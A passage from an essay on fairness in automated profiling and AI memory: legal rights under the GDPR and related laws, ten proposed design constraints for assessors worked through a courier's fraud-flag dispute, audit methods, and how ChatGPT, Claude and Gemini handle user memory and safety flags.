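These duties were due to apply to such uses from August 2026. An amendment that entered into force in July postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. Until then, people in the EU must rely mainly on the GDPR and, if they work for a platform, on the directive.

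### Who has which right

| Law | Who is covered | Notice | Access | Explanation | Correction | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | People whose data an organisation holds | Of Article 22 decisions | Copy of the data | Of Article 22 decisions | Yes, passed on to recipients | Of most Article 22 decisions |
| Platform Work Directive | Platform workers, including the self-employed | By the first working day | Under the GDPR, plus portable ratings | Written reasons for serious decisions* | If the decision infringed their rights* | Before a suspension, and on request* |
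| AI Act, high-risk duties (from December 2027) | People affected by high-risk systems | Yes | No | Role of the system and main elements | No | Staff oversight, but no appeal |
| Fair Credit Reporting Act | People with a consumer report | When a report counts against them | Yes | Main factors in a credit score | Yes, through a dispute | The agency must reinvestigate |
| SB 947 (from July 2027) | Employees in California | With the decision | Description of the data | No | No | Before discipline or dismissal |

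*Not for "business users".

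## Which design constraints should an aligned assessor follow?

The law leaves most of an assessor's design to whoever builds it. The failures described so far suggest ten constraints that an organisation could adopt before any law requires them. In the table, "proposal" marks a constraint supported by evidence of what went wrong without it, rather than by a trial of the constraint itself.

| | Constraint | How to test it | Evidence so far |
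|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Use the profile for one stated purpose | Request it for a different purpose | Proposal |
| 2 | Keep observations apart from inferences | Trace a sample of inferences back to observations | Tested on memory benchmarks |
| 3 | Store source, date, model version and uncertainty with each entry | Rebuild old scores from the stored entries | Proposal |
| 4 | Judge new evidence before seeing the old score | Hide the old score in a random half of cases | Tested on AI graders |
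| 5 | Let entries expire | Compare scores with and without expired entries | Tested in credit markets, with mixed results |
| 6 | Give some refused people a second chance | Compare their outcomes with the predictions | Simulated in lending |
| 7 | Tell the person | Count the test accounts that get a usable notice | Proposal |
| 8 | Let an independent reviewer overturn the result | Send reviewers flags known to be false | Proposal |
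| 9 | Pass corrections to every copy and derived score | Look up corrected entries at each recipient | One inconclusive software test |
| 10 | Never count a challenge against the person | File disputes for randomly chosen test accounts and compare later scores | Proposal |

### What the file should contain

The Dutch tax authority's fraud signals did much of their damage when other departments used them to refuse payment plans. To prevent such reuse, a delivery company could label every entry in its database with one purpose, such as "deciding whether to investigate a disputed delivery", and have the database reject requests made for any other reason. The company would lose some useful information and convenience. In August 2026 Anthropic extended the memory of its assistant Claude from chat to Cowork, its tool for longer tasks, so that users needn't explain their projects twice. According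 to TechRepublic's *Claude Memory Now Follows You Into Cowork* (2026), users can't turn memory off in Cowork while keeping it on in chat.

Observations and inferences need separate fields, with a link from each inference to the observations behind it. In *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, Woodward (2026) notes that Google's assistant might infer from hundreds of photos of someone at a golf course that they love golf, when they only go for their son's sake. With separate fields, the user can correct the inference without disputing the photos. *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation* (2026) tested a memory design that keeps source evidence apart from the claims drawn from it. The design outperformed existing ones on two benchmarks of long-term memory, but needed more computation whenever it stored something. The benchmarks don't measure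 whether the claims are fair to the people they describe.

Source, date and model version take little space and help to explain why a score has moved. The source also shows when two entries rest on the same evidence. Lessard, Blackburn and colleagues (2026) point out in *Distance from the Truth*, a vendor's proposal for checking merchants, that two suppliers who repeat the same error haven't confirmed it independently. Uncertainty is harder to record accurately. If an assessor gives each of 200 flags a 45% chance of being right, about 90 should prove right. If only 60 do, the assessor is overconfident.

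### How to judge the same person again

When GPT-4.1 could see an earlier wrong verdict, it corrected about half as many errors as when it couldn't. The assessor should therefore record a judgement of the new evidence before opening the history. This makes each assessment slower and at worst doubles its cost.

History can still be good evidence, so the second step should give it a stated weight. Suppose one courier in a hundred is a cheat, the new evidence doubles the odds that this courier is one, and a proven earlier theft multiplies them by five. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, the odds rise tenfold, from 1 to 99 to 10 to 99, which is a probability of about 9%. The calculation would count the theft twice if whoever judged the new evidence already knew about the theft.

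Expiry is simple to build if the assessor sets the date when it creates the entry, and if deletion also covers the scores and notes that used it. Expiry reduces accuracy, and the deletion in Chile shows that this can leave people with clean records worse off. Updating an entry is no substitute, because it suits only facts with a date in them. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a June 2026 description of ChatGPT's memory, gives the example of a note that the user is going to Singapore in July, which becomes a note that they went. An entry such as "Avoids hard questions" has no natural end date, so somebody has to choose one.

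Even with an expiry date, the assessor can't tell whether its refusals were right unless it accepts a few of the people it would otherwise refuse. It has to choose them at random and limit the losses they could cause others, for instance with a smaller loan or closer checks.

### What the person can do

A notice should reach the person before the flag has serious consequences, and it should include the facts they could answer, such as the 140 metres in Petra's case. In the earlier example, the company raises 179 flags in 10,000 checks. If three in ten of the flagged couriers dispute the flag and each review costs €15, the disputes cost about €800, or eight cents per check. The notices will also upset 99 honest people, so each notice should be worded as a question ("Where did you leave the order?"), not as a suspicion.

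The reviewer should work outside the team that runs the score, have no target for how many scores to uphold, and be able to change the entry as well as the decision. Abiri adds that deadlines should be published, reviewers should have access to the material, and remedies should fix the rule as well as the individual result. Fixing the rule matters because a single error, such as a misplaced map pin, can produce many flags.

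An assessor can correct an entry everywhere it was used only if it knows where the entry went. It needs a log of recipients and, inside its own system, a link from each score or note to the entries it used. These links multiply quickly when language models write the notes. In one test of an AI agent's memory in *Forget the Lineage* (2026), the model wrote 967 memories from 2,795 turns of conversation. Deleting an original message left the memories based on it in place. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, built a graph that marks dependent memories as outdated when their source changes. Without this step, wrong final answers rose from 3 to 11, a difference that was not statistically significant.

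An assessor must not use a person's challenge to a score as evidence about them, as may have happened to the man in prison who challenged his risk score and was then accused of "offence paralleling behaviour". It should keep disputes in a separate log that the scoring system can't read. People will then file more disputes, some in bad faith, as credit bureaus have found. The assessor may merge identical disputes, and it may act on a forged document once it has proved the forgery. It should not treat a third complaint as frivolous because the first two failed.

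### Petra's dispute under these rules

Suppose Petra's company had followed the ten constraints from the start. A customer reports on 3 March that dinner never came, and the system creates this record:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Entry | 4417 |
| Purpose | Deciding whether to investigate a disputed delivery |
| Observations | Complaint at 19:52; "delivered" pressed at 19:31, 140 metres from the map pin; customer's note asking for the side entrance |
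| Sources | Customer's app, Petra's phone, map supplier |
| Inference | Possible false delivery |
| Uncertainty | About 45% of such flags are right |
| Model version | Fraud model 3.2 |
| Effect on score | +47 |
| Sent to | The company's insurer, a partner grocery app |
| Expires | 1 June |
| Status | Open; Petra notified on 4 March |

Two days later a restaurant forgets to pack a drink, and the system adds 28 points under entry 4431, bringing Petra's score to 83. The system only sends both entries to a reviewer, whereas under the company's old rules that score meant suspension and a week without pay.

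Petra replies that the customer asked for the side entrance, which is a long way from the pin, and attaches a photograph of it. The reviewer gets her reply, the photograph, the complaint, the note, the time and the distance, but not the flag, the score or the complaint about the drink. The reviewer also looks up 25 deliveries by other couriers to the same entrance. In 23 of them, the courier's phone was between 130 and 150 metres from the pin. The distance therefore can't distinguish an honest courier from a dishonest one. That leaves only the complaint, and somebody else could easily have taken the meal. The reviewer records "no good evidence of a false delivery", then opens the full file and finds no reason to change that conclusion.

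The company withdraws the inference but keeps the observations, because the customer did complain and the phone was 140 metres away. It moves the pin and re-examines other flags from the estate. It also sends the two recipients a message: "We withdrew entry 4417 on 10 March because the inference was wrong. Delete it, recalculate any score that used it, and confirm by 17 March." The insurer confirms. The grocery app doesn't reply, so the company stops sending it data until it confirms, and tells Petra which of the two still has the entry.

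Entry 4431 listed the earlier flag among its evidence, so it goes back for reassessment as well. The restaurant's packing list shows no drink.

| Stage | Score |
|---|---|
| Before 3 March | 8 |
| After the complaint about dinner | 55 |
| After the complaint about the drink | 83 |
| Recalculated without entry 4417 | 36 |
| Recalculated without entry 4431 | 8 |

Subtracting the points would have given the same answer because this score is a simple sum. With a running average, or notes that a language model wrote after reading other notes, the company would have to replay everything since 3 March.

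### What an auditor could measure

An auditor can plant errors in test accounts, dispute them as a customer would, and time the corrections. In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) did something similar with five AI assistants in June and July 2026. They told the assistants 83 kinds of invented personal detail, checked what the memory pages showed, asked about each detail directly, then deleted everything and asked again. They chose unusual details so that a lucky guess wouldn't look like a memory.

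Reports of time to correction should account for errors that are never corrected. Suppose an assessor fixes 80 of 100 planted errors in an average of six days and never fixes the rest. Reporting only the six-day average would be accurate but misleading. It would be better to report that half the errors were corrected within seven days and a fifth were still uncorrected after 90 days.

Planted errors also help to estimate the number of real ones. If routine checks find 30 real errors and 60 of 100 planted ones, they probably catch about 60% of errors, so the files contained roughly 50 real ones. This assumes that real errors are as easy to find as planted ones. They are often harder to find, which would make 50 an underestimate.

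An auditor can measure how much earlier verdicts influence reviewers by sending them 800 flagged cases and hiding the old score in a random half. If reviewers who see the score uphold 70% of flags and those who don't uphold 45%, the 25-point gap is far larger than chance would explain (about seven points either way), so the old score is affecting their decisions. Including some cases with known answers would show whether it makes those decisions more or less accurate.

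An assessor should report the share of people who have had every copy corrected, as well as the share of copies corrected. If each entry has five copies and each copy has an independent 95% chance of being corrected, only 77% of people will have every copy corrected.

The number of appeals made and won is of little use without a check on people who didn't appeal, because systems with the same success rate can make very different numbers of errors. Memory should likewise be checked for two kinds of error. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) measures both the unsupported memories that an AI agent keeps and the supported ones it discards. An agent that remembered nothing would score perfectly on the first measure, even though it had discarded every supported memory.

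### Where the constraints conflict

Openness helps cheats as well as honest people. *Strategic Classification*, by Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, gave this problem its name. It models people who change their data, at some cost, to get a better result from a known rule. Suppose that passing a lender's cut-off of 500 is worth €300 to an applicant and that faking a point costs €10. Anyone with a true score between 470 and 500 gains by faking a pass. If the lender raises the cut-off to 530, people below 500 no longer gain by faking. But an applicant with a true score of 510, who deserves a loan, now has to spend €200 on faking to get one.

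In *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing*, Prost (2026) found a similar drawback in simulations of reputation scores. Ranking people by their weakest signal made fake identities and collusion less profitable, but it also weakened the link between rank and quality for honest accounts. An assessor does better to rely on features that people can improve only by becoming a better risk, such as repaying on time. It can reasonably keep the weights of easily faked features secret, as long as an outside auditor can test them and people can still see the facts recorded about them.

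Deleting entries conflicts with keeping an audit trail. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) criticizes mem0, a memory tool for AI agents, for overwriting old values and so losing the history of a correction. *Forget the Lineage* found that mem0 version 2.2.1 writes the text of a deleted memory into a history table, where the person presumably doesn't expect it. An assessor can meet most of both demands by logging which entry it withdrew, when and why, without the entry's text. It can also encrypt each entry with a separate key and destroy that key when it deletes the entry, which makes copies in old backups unreadable. This permanently destroys some evidence, including evidence that a wrongly flagged person might need in court. Offering the person a copy before deletion would solve much of this problem.

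A fixed expiry date would be reckless for a credible report of rape. The assessor could instead keep an entry that serious only if a reviewer renews it every few years, after hearing from the accused. Limiting its use to one purpose is especially important here, because the entry may last for decades. Some people would still be wrongly banned for a long time, and a few dangerous people might persuade a reviewer to let their entries lapse.

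Second chances cause losses that often fall on others. If Petra's old company gave 18 flagged couriers a second chance and eight of them cheated, at €40 a week each, the losses over four weeks would be about €1,300. The company should pay for these losses, not the customers or restaurants. If the other ten proved honest, the estimated share of correct flags would have a margin of error of about 23 percentage points either way because the sample is so small, but the result would still refute a claim that 95% of flags are right. Such an experiment is unacceptable with people suspected of sexual violence, so in those cases the assessor has to learn from investigations and later evidence.

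### How much protection for which decision?

A flag can justify one response and not another. Let *p* be the probability that it is right, *C* the harm of acting against an innocent person and *L* the harm of doing nothing about a guilty one. Acting is worthwhile if *pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

Suppose a cheat who keeps working costs €100 before the next check. Asking an honest courier for a photograph costs them perhaps €1 of their time, so the company should ask whenever *p* is above 1%. If wrongly suspending an honest courier costs €500, suspension is justified only when *p* is above 83%. Petra's flag, at 45%, justified only asking for a photograph.

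When *L* is very large, as with violence, the formula allows action on weak evidence, and so allows many false flags. Serious cases therefore need faster notice and better review, even if the assessor acts first. Decisions about jobs, homes, credit or liberty should meet all ten constraints, and a person should make the decision before it takes effect unless someone is in immediate danger.

A tutoring program that picks the next exercise doesn't need an independent reviewer. It would probably be enough to give the pupil a page to read and delete the program's notes, and to have the notes expire after a few weeks. But a year of easy questions could keep Leena out of the advanced class, even if a single one does her no harm, so the designer should judge the stakes by a note's total effect over the time it is kept.

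### What should a language model remember about its users?

Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, analysed 2,050 memories from the accounts of 80 ChatGPT users. ChatGPT had created 96% of them without being asked, and *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) found a similar share, 95%, among 7,051 memory updates. Just over half of the 2,050 memories contained psychological information, such as that the user "has a fear of failure", particularly over career decisions.

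Dash and colleagues also found that 84% of the memories were directly grounded in what users had said. That is reassuring about invention, and less so about persistence. Somebody may well have talked about fear of failure on one bad evening, and the note could still be shaping their career advice two years later. (Both studies concern an older form of ChatGPT's memory.)

An assistant can safely note, in words close to the original, what users ask it to remember, what they say about themselves, and what they did. For Leena, that would be "skipped questions 7 and 9 on 3 March, reason unknown". If a guess would help with teaching, the assistant can store it as something to check, such as "Ask whether the diagrams load." It should show her every note that could affect a later answer, including the guesses, with the source of each.

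An aligned assessor should decline to judge when the evidence can't support a judgement. Estimates of one person's character from their writing are only a little better than guesses, so an assistant shouldn't rate a user's conscientiousness. It should also decline when its only evidence is one of its own earlier notes, or when the result would go to someone with power over a person who doesn't know they are being assessed. For example, if a landlord asks it to rate an unaware applicant's honesty from a few emails, it should refuse, but it can still list which statements in the application a document could confirm.

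Refusing to judge is harder to defend when someone may be about to hurt themselves or others, because an assistant that ignores the signs has in effect judged that there is no danger.

### What developers promise

The largest AI developers have published fairly detailed rules on memory. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* and Google's *Personal Intelligence* differ most on what users can see and how they treat sensitive topics.

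| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | On | On for individuals, off for organisations | Off for connected apps |
| What users can read | A summary that may omit details | Every topic in memory | Past chats, and the sources Gemini used if it cites them |
| Sensitive topics | Can appear if the user shares them | Off unless the user opts in | Aims not to make unprompted assumptions |
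| Correcting a mistake | Edit the summary or tell ChatGPT | Edit the topic or tell Claude | Tell Gemini |

Anthropic has the strictest rules on content. Its August 2026 announcement, *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, says that users who opt in to sensitive topics see a notice each time Claude saves one. Claude never stores criminal history or immigration status, even on request, because these entries could do a great deal of harm if the wrong people saw them.

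OpenAI seems to have loosened its position on storing sensitive information. According to Dash and colleagues, earlier documentation said that ChatGPT was trained not to remember such information unless the user asked, but 35% of their participants had health information in memory. The current help page warns users that sensitive information can appear, which describes the practice more accurately but protects users less.

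The audit by Jarin and colleagues, which used only two invented people, gives some idea of how the controls work in practice. ChatGPT's memory page showed 40% of the invented details, while direct questions brought out 71%. Claude had no such gap. After the researchers deleted everything, ChatGPT still revealed details in about 18% of tests, Replika in 15%, Copilot in 10%, Gemini in 4% and Claude in 2%. Anthropic has since redesigned Claude's memory.

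That redesign made individual notes easier to read and edit, but it weakened deletion. Under Claude's old system, deleting a conversation also removed it from the memory summary. Now the memories made from it stay until the user deletes them separately. ChatGPT's saved memories work the same way. OpenAI also offers an option called "Don't mention this again", which is easy to mistake for deletion but only reduces references to a topic and leaves the source in place.

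OpenAI also judges its users for purposes other than personalisation. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* explains that ChatGPT predicts whether someone is under 18 from signals such as the topics they discuss and the times of day they use it, and the prediction can change even when nothing about the person has. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that the system has put more than a few adults in the teenage version. It nevertheless meets several of the constraints. If a new prediction moves an adult to that version, they get an email, keep their account, and can prove their age with a selfie or an identity document, after which OpenAI stops predicting it. The drawback is that they must give more personal data to an outside company, which, according to OpenAI, deletes the images within seven days.

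ChatGPT's "safety summaries" are hard for users to challenge. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes them as short notes on earlier signs of suicide, self-harm or violence, which ChatGPT uses in later chats only when there is a serious safety concern. They have a narrow purpose and a time limit, and in OpenAI's tests they made safe responses more common. Their average score for factual accuracy was 4.34 out of 5, so some contain mistakes. The announcement mentions no way for users to see or correct them. Showing these notes could harm someone in crisis or help someone planning violence avoid detection. A reasonable compromise would be to let users see them once the danger has passed, or to have an outside clinician check a random sample.

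Other flags can lead to a ban. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says that trained staff assess flagged accounts in context, and that OpenAI notifies law enforcement when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. Users can appeal a ban, and OpenAI reviews appeals "to confirm the outcome", but it does not say whether a different person does the review or how often the outcome changes.
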